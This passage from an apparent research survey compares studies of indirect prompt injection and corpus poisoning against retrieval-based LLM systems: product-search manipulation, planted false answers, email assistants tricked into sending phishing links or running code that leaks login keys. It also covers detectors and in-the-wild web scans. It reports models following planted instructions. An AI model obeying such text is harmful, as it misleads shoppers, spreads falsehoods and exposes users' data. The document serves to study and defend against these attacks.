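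In CORE's original tests, 86.6 percent of targets reached the top three. In the direct test here, where Qwen3-8B both wrote the texts and chose the products, only about 30 percent did. Retrieval and reranking therefore account for less than half of the gap between CORE's published rates and its end-to-end rates. Qwen3-8B may write less persuasive texts than the larger models did, and the products and prompts also differ.

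For products that started in sixth place, attacks written by language models mostly succeeded more often end to end than in the frozen test. Only TAP with BM25 did slightly worse.

| Attack | BM25, frozen | BM25, end to end | Dense, frozen | Dense, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 57.0% | 63.5% | 55.0% | 75.5% |
| CORE-review | 60.0% | 65.0% | 56.0% | 67.5% |
| TAP | 57.5% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% |
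| Instruction override | 48.0% | 28.0% | 42.5% | 30.0% |

The gradient-based attacks succeeded in 2 to 6.5 percent of cases end to end. Across all seven attacks, the success rate averaged 32.8 percent with a frozen list and 33.1 percent end to end.

CORE-reason's four-point gain in tenth place is only 16 of 400 listings, which could be chance. But its success rate rose with both retrievers and in both positions, by up to 20.5 points. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to the retriever, which scores these texts higher because they repeat the query. A frozen list keeps the document in its old place, so it doesn't show whether the document's rank would rise or fall.

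### Where the difference arises

Dividing each stage's figure by the one before it gives the share of listings that get through that stage. Multiplying the three shares gives overall success:

$$S_g = S_r \times \frac{E_\rho}{S_r} \times \frac{S_g}{E_\rho}$$

The table applies this to the end-to-end results for products that started in tenth place.

| Attack and retriever | Retrieved | Passed on, of those retrieved | Recommended, of those passed on | Overall |
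|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason, dense | 98.5% | 74% | 81% | 59.0% |
| CORE-reason, BM25 | 91.0% | 69% | 77% | 48.0% |
| CORE-review, dense | 95.0% | 65% | 76% | 47.0% |
| CORE-review, BM25 | 89.5% | 68% | 76% | 46.5% |
| TAP, dense | 87.0% | 52% | 90% | 41.0% |
| TAP, BM25 | 89.5% | 45% | 98% | 39.5% |
| Override, dense | 68.0% | 38% | 69% | 17.5% |
| Override, BM25 | 50.5% | 31% | 77% | 12.0% |

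CORE-reason with dense retrieval succeeds about 4.9 times as often as the override with BM25. Its listing is 1.95 times as likely to be retrieved, 2.4 times as likely to pass reranking once retrieved, and 1.05 times as likely to be recommended once it reaches the generator. When both attacks use BM25, CORE-reason succeeds four times as often, and the generator recommends the two kinds of listing it receives at almost the same rate. Almost all of the advantage comes from retrieval and reranking, with reranking contributing slightly more.

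Part of the share attributed to the reranker may be due to the retriever, because the order in which listings arrive affects how the reranker ranks them. The override's figures for the last stage are also based on few cases. With BM25, only 31 of 200 listings reached the generator, and 24 of those succeeded.

A generator that picked three of its five products at random would recommend an attacked listing among them 60 percent of the time. The CORE texts reach 76 to 81 percent, so most of their success comes from getting into the top five. The gradient-based attacks got 44 of 1,200 listings into the top five, and the generator recommended 15 of those, about a third.

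TAP is the exception. The generator recommended TAP's products in 90 to 98 percent of the cases where it received them, but the reranker passed on only about half of the retrieved listings. TAP was also by far the most successful attack in the direct test. A shop that sends its search results straight to the generator might therefore be more vulnerable to TAP than to CORE, although CORE does better in the full pipeline.

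Success also depends somewhat on how well the product matches the query. Yin and colleagues examined how each attack changed the ranking quality of the top five products. The CORE texts were about equally effective for exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products, while TAP was much weaker for irrelevant ones. This analysis covers the attacks' effect on the generator's input, not their success rates in the final answer.

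### False answers in a question-answering system

A factual question, unlike a request for product recommendations, usually has one correct answer, and a document in the collection may already state it. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reports an early end-to-end test of this case. The collection held 119 Wikipedia pages that answered 119 questions, along with 3,000 unrelated pages. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a document that supported a false answer.

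The system split every document into chunks and gave the six closest ones to Llama 3 8B, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. The team reworded the questions, mainly because the models might have seen the originals in training. The rewording also fits their assumption that an attacker knows roughly what people will ask but not the exact words.

Each answer was classed as correct, false, ambiguous (containing both the correct and the false answer) or inconclusive. Without any planted text, 74.8 percent of answers were correct. With one false document added per question, 19.3 percent were false and another 18.5 percent were ambiguous.

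They then tried techniques that add text to help the document rank. Copying the question just before the false claim raised the share of false answers to 38.7 percent, or 58.0 percent when ambiguous answers are included. Adding connecting sentences written by a language model gave 37.0 and 52.9 percent. The two gradient-based techniques produced 18.5 to 24.4 percent false answers, at best slightly more than the plain document.

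De Stefano and colleagues summarise their results as a success rate of around 40 percent for most attacks, or up to 60 percent if ambiguous answers count as successes. In this default set-up, those figures fit only the two best techniques, and the other two did much worse.

The team also combined settings that had each seemed to reduce attacks, using GPT-4 and twelve chunks per question. False documents rewritten in full by Phi-3, a small language model, were the most successful, producing false answers to 42.9 percent of the questions. Documents with the copied question reached 31.9 percent, the plain document 21.0 percent and the gradient-based techniques 16.8 to 22.7 percent. The rewritten documents produced more false answers than those with the copied question even though they supplied fewer chunks per prompt, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.9.

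These results agree with those from product search, but the comparison is narrower because every attack started from a document GPT-4 wrote. The gradient-based techniques supplied only the extra text meant to help retrieval. Across 119 questions, the rewritten documents succeeded 51 times, compared with 38 for the documents with the copied question.

Two of the three rerankers that De Stefano and colleagues tried made almost no difference to the attacks, and the third reduced attacks but also roughly halved the share of correct answers from the clean collection. Having more correct documents helped somewhat. In a test based on 20 questions, six planted documents succeeded about 60 percent of the time against one correct document and about 45 percent against four.

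### Several planted passages per question

Reported success rates are much higher for later attacks, partly because they plant more text. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models write and rewrite passages that support a false answer. They kept only passages that were similar enough to the question and that led a test model to the false answer, then inserted five for each target question.

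With GPT-4o as the generator and five retrieved passages, the attack succeeded for 92 percent of questions from Natural Questions (a collection of real search questions), 86 percent from MS MARCO and 100 percent from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. With ten retrieved passages, the rates fell to 81, 76 and 88 percent.

On Natural Questions, about 95 percent of the passages in the top five were planted, so the model received almost no evidence against the false answer. When it received ten passages, at least half came from the ordinary collection, and the attack became less effective, though its 81 percent success rate was still high. A single edited listing faces much stronger competition.

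The number of planted passages matters for older attacks too. Chang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with one planted document and Llama 2 7B as the generator, and it succeeded 58 percent of the time. Li and colleagues tested the same attack on the same model and collection with five planted passages, and it succeeded 91 percent of the time. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but De Stefano and colleagues also found that success rose when they planted more documents.

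Li and colleagues count a success whenever the false answer appears in the output, even if the correct one does too, whereas De Stefano and colleagues would classify some of these answers as ambiguous. In the main CPA-RAG tests, Li and colleagues also rank passages by embedding similarity alone. They did insert passages into a commercial system on Alibaba's BaiLian platform, which has a reranker, and showed examples of false answers, but they reported no success rate.

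*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim between passages. One passage makes a false statement about a related subject, and another links that subject to the one in the question. Neither passage states the false answer, but a model that combines them will infer it. *InceptionRAG* also adds optimised endings to make the passages seem more authoritative.

Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 80 percent on three datasets and three language models. Against a defence that looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, the attack succeeded 72.3 percent of the time on Natural Questions, compared with at most 16.7 percent for earlier attacks. Larger models were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at drawing the inference.

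This design makes retrieval harder, since the system has to return both passages. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being retrieved, both would appear 81 percent of the time. To improve those chances, the attack puts the user's question at the start of the text, so the passages closely match the question even though neither answers it.

### Fixed commands that do get retrieved

Answer tests by Chang and colleagues suggest that fixed commands can be an effective form of attack, despite the override's poor result in product search. They used the same 11 collections and planted command as in their retrieval tests. The command was to answer "Yes" to everything, and an optimised trigger got it retrieved. Across 11 language models, the success rate was often close to 100 percent, though it was lower on MS MARCO, where retrieval failed more often.

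The success rates exclude queries that the system already answered with "Yes" before the attack, since otherwise some correct answers would count as successful attacks. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer.

Li and colleagues also tested a fixed command, a template containing the question and the false answer. With GPT-4o and five retrieved passages, it succeeded 80 percent of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 92 percent for their own method. On MS MARCO, both succeeded 86 percent of the time with five passages. With ten, the fixed command succeeded 80 percent of the time and their method 76 percent.

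These results limit what the product search comparison can show. The override there had no text to make it relevant to the query, while the CORE texts repeated the query or discussed the product. When an attacker makes a command relevant to the query, text written by a language model can lose much or all of its advantage, at least in systems without a reranker. Relevance to the query seems to matter more than whether a language model wrote the text.

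### Attacks on an email assistant

Chang and colleagues also tested assistants that can search a mailbox and act on what they find. They used a mailbox from the public Enron email collection, had a language model generate ten questions about it, and planted one malicious email for each question. They ran every test five times, so each figure below covers 50 runs. The assistants used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have replaced.

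In the "supplied" tests, the malicious text was already in the assistant's context. In the "retrieved" tests, the assistant had to find the malicious text, to which the team had added a trigger and the user's question. The last row shows results for several cooperating agents instead of a single one.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, supplied | GPT-4o, retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, supplied | GPT-4o-mini, retrieved |
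|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Pass on a self-copying instruction | 1% | 18% | 83% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Run harmful code, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Run harmful code, several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

The assistant found the combined text in 98 to 100 percent of cases, but the attack's success rate ranged from 2 to 98 percent. In the fixed-answer task, the attack had worked almost every time in the simpler systems, but GPT-4o complied in at most 16 percent of runs. Chang and colleagues write that a retrieved text can consistently hijack a system, but this depends heavily on the task and the model.

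The best-known result is that several cooperating GPT-4o agents ran code that sent out the user's private login keys 80 percent of the time. The abstract gives the rate as over 80 percent, but the measured average is exactly 80. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the original email and trusted the code because it came from another agent. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the code.

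In seven of the twelve comparisons, the retrieved version did better than the supplied one. Including the user's question in the email may have made the email's instructions seem more relevant to the task. But the two versions contain different text, and some rates varied by around 20 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Like CORE-reason's gains, these results show that a test that skips retrieval can understate an attack's success as well as overstate it.

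### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in nearly everything that affects a success rate, so an attack with a 50 percent rate in one study is not necessarily half as dangerous as an attack with a 100 percent rate in another.

| Study | Goal | Attacker's change | Collection | Reranker | Answering model | Source of the text | Rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Product in the top three | Edits one listing | Amazon products | Listwise | Qwen3-8B | Language model, fixed command or gradients | Attacked listings |
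| De Stefano and colleagues | False answer | Inserts one document in most tests | 3,119 Wikipedia pages | None by default | Llama 3 8B by default | Language model, often with added triggers | 119 questions |
| Chang and colleagues, answers | "Yes" to every question | Inserts one document | 11 public collections | None | 11 open models | Fixed command with optimised trigger | Queries not already answered "Yes" |
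| Chang and colleagues, email | Fixed answer or harmful action | Inserts one email | One Enron mailbox | None | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Fixed instructions with optimised trigger | 10 questions, five runs each |
| Li and colleagues | False answer | Inserts five passages | Three public collections | None in the main tests | Eight models | Several language models | 100 questions per collection |
| Zhang and colleagues | False answer | Inserts linked passages | Three datasets | Not part of their RAG model | Three models | Constructed passages with optimised endings | Targeted questions |

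Only Yin and colleagues measure success with a listwise reranker in place, and only they edit a document that already ranks. The question-answering attacks have to get new documents retrieved, but they only have to change one answer, and some fill most of the model's context with planted text.

### Narrow or severe

Yin and colleagues call the threat to product search "narrower than reported", while Chang and colleagues call indirect prompt injection a "practical and severe threat". Much of the apparent conflict comes from their different starting points. Yin and colleagues took published attacks with reported success rates of around 80 percent and found that several of them failed in a longer pipeline. Chang and colleagues started with malicious text that no ordinary query retrieved and found a way to get it retrieved.

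"Narrower" describes the number of methods that work more than the risk from those that do. The two CORE attacks still succeeded about half the time for products in tenth place, and more often for those in sixth. A seller gains a lot if their boots appear in half of the relevant recommendations instead of none. Yin and colleagues also call the threat narrower because the attacks are easy to detect, but that is separate from how often undetected attacks succeed.

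The attacks also differ in possible harm: a shopper who gets a poor recommendation may lose some money, while someone whose assistant sends out private login keys could lose control of other computers. Stealing keys can do severe harm even if it rarely succeeds, but the evidence for how often it succeeds comes from ten questions about one mailbox.

Retrieval can largely explain why the two studies' results for fixed commands differ. The override succeeded in 15 percent of cases when attached to product listings in tenth place, partly because many of those listings were no longer retrieved. The command that Chang and colleagues planted succeeded almost every time on many collections when it had an optimised trigger and there was no reranker.

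It is still unclear how well a triggered command would survive a reranker. Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or hybrid retrieval, and they acknowledge that either might weaken their attack. The frozen results from product search are a rough guide, because they show how an override performs when it is certain to be retrieved. From tenth place, it succeeded in 41 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the retriever. But those overrides were in real product listings, and a planted document with little relevant content might do worse.

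Yin and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, which they knew to be vulnerable, and Chang and colleagues used older commercial models for their email tests. Neither study shows whether a more recent model would follow the same injected text.

Finally, most of these rates are for attacks prepared for the user's query. Chang and colleagues found that rewording the query lowered retrieval by less than 10 percentage points on most of the collections they tested, so an attack does not require the exact words. But text tuned to "waterproof hiking boots for wide feet" may have little effect on a search with a different purpose, such as one for light summer boots. A seller who wants both customers would have to write for both searches.

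## Filters built to detect injected text

A retriever or reranker removes an injection only when the planted text happens to make its document look less relevant to the query. A detector usually reads one document at a time and estimates whether someone planted text there to steer a model, regardless of what the shopper searched for. Relevance ranking and a detector might both catch the order to praise a coffee chain, but an invented review can make the boots listing look more relevant, so stopping it requires a detector.

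Many detectors are guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe before another model reads it. Yin and colleagues ran four of them on their attacked product listings.

### How to score a detector

A detector can miss attacks, and it can flag clean text. Recall ($R$) is the share of attacked documents that it flags. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged documents that really contain an attack. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

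$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a guard checks 100 attacked and 100 clean listings and flags 80 of the attacked ones and 20 of the clean ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 80 percent. A guard that flags one attacked listing and nothing else has perfect precision, but its recall is 1 percent and its F1 is about 2 percent.

The false-positive rate, which is the share of clean documents that the guard flags, is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged documents that are clean. Both are 20 percent in the first example, but they differ when clean documents outnumber attacked ones.

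### Ready-made guards

Yin and colleagues tested the released versions of Qwen3Guard and of Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2. They also trained a version of Prompt Guard 2 on their own attacks. In the balanced test, they paired every attacked listing with the same listing before the attack. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
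|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| CORE-review | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| CORE-reason | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| SRP | 25.7% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% |
| RAF | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| STS | 73.8% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 98.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged no clean listings, so its F1 of 95.6 percent on the override texts means it caught about 92 percent of them. It caught roughly one in 400 CORE-review texts and none of the CORE-reason or TAP texts.

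Llama Guard 4 did worse than its F1 suggests. Judging by its scores, it flagged about 8 percent of clean listings but only 6 or 7 percent of those with a CORE text, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Qwen3Guard flagged only around 1 percent of clean listings, so Yin and colleagues are too harsh on it when they write that both filters constantly flag clean content. Most of Qwen3Guard's alarms were false because it caught hardly any attacks.

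These models probably miss injected texts because they look for other things. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, tried a safety classifier in the style of Llama Guard on CORE texts, and it flagged 0.2 to 0.3 percent of them. Such a classifier looks for harmful content, and a glowing product review contains none. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect injections, and Yin and colleagues attribute its two successes to explicit markers in the override and STS texts. Its misses on TAP are harder to explain this way. The examples that guide TAP's attacker model demand promotion outright, yet Prompt Guard 2 missed every TAP text, so it evidently doesn't recognise commands in general.

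Prompt Guard 2 therefore works best on an attack that retrieval already weakens. From tenth place, adding the guard would cut the override's end-to-end success rate from 14.8 to about 1.2 percent and leave CORE-reason's at 53.5 percent. This estimate assumes that the guard's misses are unrelated to the losses at retrieval and reranking.

### A guard trained on the same seven attacks

For the fine-tuned guard, Yin and colleagues split their 345 queries into 30 percent for training (104 queries), 20 percent for development and 50 percent for testing. They trained it on equal numbers of attacked and clean listings. The guard averaged an F1 of 96.9 percent on the balanced test, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 97.3 percent. On a second test with about nine clean listings for each attacked one, it averaged 81.2 percent.

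They conclude that the guard "detects every attack", which means that it detects each of the seven methods at a high rate, not that it detects every attacked document. The scores imply that it missed about 6 percent of the TAP texts and 15 percent of the RAF texts.

The guard had also been trained on all seven attack methods. The appendix explains that no query appears in more than one part of the data, which prevents the guard from recognising a product it was trained on, but each part contains every attack method. The test therefore shows that the guard recognises new texts from familiar methods, but not how it would handle an eighth method or CORE texts that follow a different outline.

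A harder test is to train the guard on six methods and try it on the seventh. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) ran a similar test on a related problem, in which users try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98 percent of attacks from four families, each left out of training in turn, with no false positives. Generalising may be easier there because all the attacks have the same goal.

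In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, leaving out one whole dataset at a time. He concluded that ordinary tests overestimate how well such classifiers generalise. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most influential features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset. A classifier could also tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time, so a detector can learn differences between datasets as well as signs of an attack.

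The product listings may contain shortcuts too. Every attacked listing in the balanced test is its clean partner with text added, and the test includes no listings with harmless additions. A guard could do well partly by flagging listings that are unusually long or have essay-style headings.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

An equal mix of attacked and clean listings is convenient for training, but a real catalogue would contain far fewer attacks. With $r$ clean documents for each attacked one, the false discovery rate is

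$$\text{FDR}=\frac{r\cdot\text{FPR}}{r\cdot\text{FPR}+R}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. On most attacks in the balanced test, the fine-tuned guard had a false discovery rate of 2.7 percent and a recall close to 100 percent, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.8 percent. If neither error rate changes, the false discovery rate rises to 20 percent with nine clean listings per attack and to about 97 percent with 1,000. In a shop with a million clean listings and a thousand attacked ones, the guard would flag some 28,000 honest listings to catch the thousand.

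The measured rates at one to nine are higher than this calculation predicts, ranging from 25 percent for CORE-reason to 34 percent for the override. Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to the imbalance and say the guard does not flag too many clean listings, but the imbalance alone would account for a rate of only 20 percent.

The differences between attacks suggest a partial explanation. The false discovery rate is highest for the override, which retrieval removes most often, and lowest for the two CORE styles. The clean listings in this test came from each query's reranked top ten. If the team also kept the lists that no longer contained the attacked listing, there would have been about 14 clean listings for each attacked one with the override, and between nine and ten with CORE-reason. With those ratios, a false-positive rate of about 3.6 percent fits the results for all seven attacks.

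That is still above the 2.8 percent in the balanced test. The clean listings in that test were the target listings before the attack, while the second test used competing products, which the guard may flag more often. The paper says every list had one attacked listing and nine clean ones, so the changed ratio is only a guess that fits the numbers.

When attacks are this rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising recall. At one attack per 1,000 clean listings, a guard with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent for even half its alarms to be correct. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that treats a very low false-positive rate as a primary requirement for this reason. Prompt Guard 2 as released meets that requirement on these listings, but in doing so it misses the attacks that work best.

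### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues built a detector for the kind of text that the ready-made guards miss. Three of the four researchers had also worked on CORE. The detector uses GPT-4o-mini to score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, manufactured urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that ends in a verdict. In practice, it flags a listing when the strongest device scores at least 0.8. The shop then moves the listing to the bottom of the ranking and can tell the seller why.

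The system caught 89.6 percent of the reasoning-style texts and 96.2 percent of the reviews in a set of 1,152 CORE texts. It flagged 1.2 percent of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three.

These averages combine very different detection rates for shopping and other kinds of search. The system caught 97.5 percent of the reasoning texts and all the reviews on Amazon products, compared with 50 percent of the reasoning texts and 77 percent of the reviews on web pages. An argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch, and the texts the system missed contained few attacks on competitors.

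CORE texts are also long. The median attacked listing had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for the median honest text. A rule that flagged anything above 3,437 characters caught 87 percent of the reasoning texts and 80 percent of the reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings. The length rule then did no better than chance, but the persuasion scores still separated attacked from honest texts fairly well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.96.

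The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5 to 19 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the full versions. The detector at its normal threshold hardly reduced this, to between 15 and 19 percent. With no attack, Amazon targets reached the top three about 7 percent of the time, so a seller who accepts a weaker text can avoid detection and still do better than without one.

The detector mostly misses text that doesn't argue. One test attack gave a long list of possible users and settings for a product. The detector flagged it in only one of 120 cases, though the attack improved the product's rank for 17.5 percent of queries. The main results also call for caution because GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts. Using GPT-4o as the judge produced almost the same flags, but it belongs to the same model family.

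### Combining relevance with signs of abuse

*SearchInject* looks at the query as well as the document. For each retrieved page, it computes three signals. The first is the page's relevance score $r$. The second, $a$, measures search abuse, such as repeated query terms, a title stuffed with them or text copied from another source. The third, $i$, estimates from short sequences of words and characters how likely the page is to contain an instruction. A logistic regression combines them into a risk score:

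$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4\,ar+\beta_5\,ir)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1, and the products $ar$ and $ir$ let the weight of the warning signs depend on the page's relevance. The system goes down a list of 100 candidates, withholding every page whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, until it has kept ten.

The researchers tested it on 300 questions about scientific claims. For each question, they built four kinds of planted page: pages with stuffed titles, pages that open with a summary written for the query, near copies of relevant abstracts, and pages with query terms in hidden metadata. Exposure here means the planted page is among the ten pages the model would receive.

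| Retriever | Exposure without filter | Exposure with filter | Clean pages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Hybrid | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |

The filter's combined score removed most planted pages and lowered ranking quality (nDCG@10) for clean searches by only about 0.001. It withheld slightly more clean pages than the 0.5 percent target. Using the instruction signal alone left exposure at about 42 percent. The abuse signal alone brought it down to 14 percent but lowered nDCG@10 for clean searches by 0.11. The three versions withheld different amounts of clean text, so the comparison can't show whether the product terms in the formula help.

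Instructions phrased like ordinary questions, which resemble what people write on legitimate pages, got through most often. With the hybrid retriever, planted requests to judge the sentiment of a text still reached the model 50 percent of the time, and conversational requests 48 percent.

The training and test sets contained different types of planted instruction, which makes this a better test of new attacks than the one for the fine-tuned guard. But all four page constructions appeared in both sets, and the researchers froze the pages before the final test. They also used only simple retrievers, not modern dense ones.

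The tests did not establish whether the filter prevents any harm. The team gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the unfiltered results for 104 cases in which the planted page was in the top five. An automated check confirmed no hijacks and left four cases unresolved for each model and prompt. Filtering removed the planted page in 83 of the 104 cases, but because no attack was confirmed to succeed without the filter, the team could not measure a reduction in successful attacks. The researchers chose the final check after seeing preliminary labels, and two planned human reviewers were unavailable.

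### When the attacker adapts

Apart from the shortened CORE texts, nobody revised the attacks in these tests to get past the detector. A real attacker, such as a seller whose listing disappears from the results, could keep changing the text until the listing reappears.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including detectors. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. They gave the attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, whatever the effort. They tested on benchmarks for chatbots and agents, where the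 attacker doesn't have to get a document retrieved.

Tests with fixed texts can also overstate how well a model resists by itself. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task and feedback after each failure, the rate rose to 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 percent for the other five.

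Rewording an injection to evade a detector can make it less effective. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) paraphrased injections until Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI let almost all of them through. The original injections succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for the versions aimed at Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8 percent for those aimed at the ProtectAI classifier. A detector that attackers can evade nearly every time may therefore still prevent more than half of the successful attacks, because the wording it detects can also be what makes an injection work. In product search, the reworded injection would also have to keep matching the query.

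Some detectors have held up better. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low error rates against an automated attack that had revised its templates with the detector in place, though that test used only one search method and far less effort than the 12-defence study. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge in which participants could revise their emails repeatedly, detectors blocked many attacks that had already made the assistant start the unwanted action. All these results are compatible if a detector mainly raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. That may deter a seller who wants one product recommended a little more often, but someone trying to steal private login keys has more reason to continue.

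### Useful documents that filters discard

Every false alarm removes a useful document. At a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent, about a quarter of clean ten-product lists would lose at least one listing, if the errors are independent. The shopper may never notice the missing listing, but the seller loses a possible sale and may not learn why.

Filters are especially likely to wrongly flag or remove text from documents that legitimately contain instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured a false-positive rate of 5.7 percent on harmless retrieved text. Most of the false alarms came from text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation that describes commands. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows a filter removing harmless text from a recipe document after a user asked for the ingredients of chocolate chip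 cookies. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces such mistakes to shortcuts in the defences it examined, which reacted to a text's position in the input, particular trigger words and certain topics, whether or not the text was malicious.

A filter that raises few false alarms in one setting may raise more in another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 2.7 percent of those with three, but it flagged about 8 percent of the clean product listings.

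More capable general models have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find injections in web pages, it caught about 97 percent of them in the HTML version but also flagged 14 percent of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 percent of the clean pages but caught about 80 percent of the attacks. A small detector that the team trained on pairs of attacked and clean copies of the same page did better than both, with an F1 of 98.3 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.4 percent. It costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with 19 to 181 dollars for the large models. Like the fine-tuned product guard, it had an advantage because its test set came from the same source as its training data.

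A model's ability to spot injections is also a poor guide to whether it will follow them during a task. Chen and colleagues found that in 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in a separate detection test. An operator who relies on the answering model to ignore injections it can recognise would miss these cases, but a separate check before the page reaches the model could stop them.

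Shops could alter every listing instead of trying to detect attacks. Yu and colleagues compared their detector with two such methods, paraphrasing all descriptions or cutting them to 500 characters. On 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing blocked 98, while cutting and the detector each blocked 104. Paraphrasing and cutting pushed 4.0 and 4.5 percent of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6 percent for the detector. Neither method identifies the seller who planted the text. But the detector did worse than both on 51 successful rewrites that used tricks such as invented statistics or a more confident tone. It blocked 10 of them, while paraphrasing blocked 35 and cutting blocked 30.

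## What has been observed on the open web and in current products

The success rates in the pipeline studies come from text that researchers planted in collections they controlled. On the open web, an attacker has to publish a page and wait for someone's assistant to find it. In April 2026, Google, the security company Forcepoint and a separate research team each published results from searching the web for planted instructions. Most of what they found was crude and resembled the instruction override more than text written by language models.

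### What the web scans found

Google searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month but leaves out most social media. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each phrase looked out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the phrases attackers use.

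Some of the remaining texts were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, and others were instructions to include useful context in summaries. Some site owners used them to promote their own business, while others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

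Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts and does not say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. Google also uses "malicious" in its headings only for data theft and destruction, so the increase may not include search promotion, the aim closest to the product tests.

Some of the search promotion was more polished. Google describes one intricate text as "seemingly generated by an automated SEO suite" (search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher). This is the strongest candidate in any of the scans for an injection written by a language model, though Google does not establish what wrote it or whether it worked.

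In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live sites, nine of which hid the instructions from human visitors. One injection specified a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another asked assistants to credit the site's author and suggest hiring him. Sewani reports no case of an agent carrying out any of the ten instructions, but thinks that shared templates are a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

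The third scan gives a better idea of scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl and added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. It confirmed 15,387 injections. In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

Many of these texts were copies. The team grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95 percent of all cases. The most common template, an instruction to output random numbers, occurred 3,504 times. Only about 10 percent of the injections were meant to influence reputation or visibility, and 13 were meant to steal data. The 1,040 that promoted content or products came from 35 hosts.

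Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. A search system that indexes only page text would not pass these to a model. Other injections were in user-written content on large platforms, such as job listings, where an attacker can benefit from a page that already ranks in search results.

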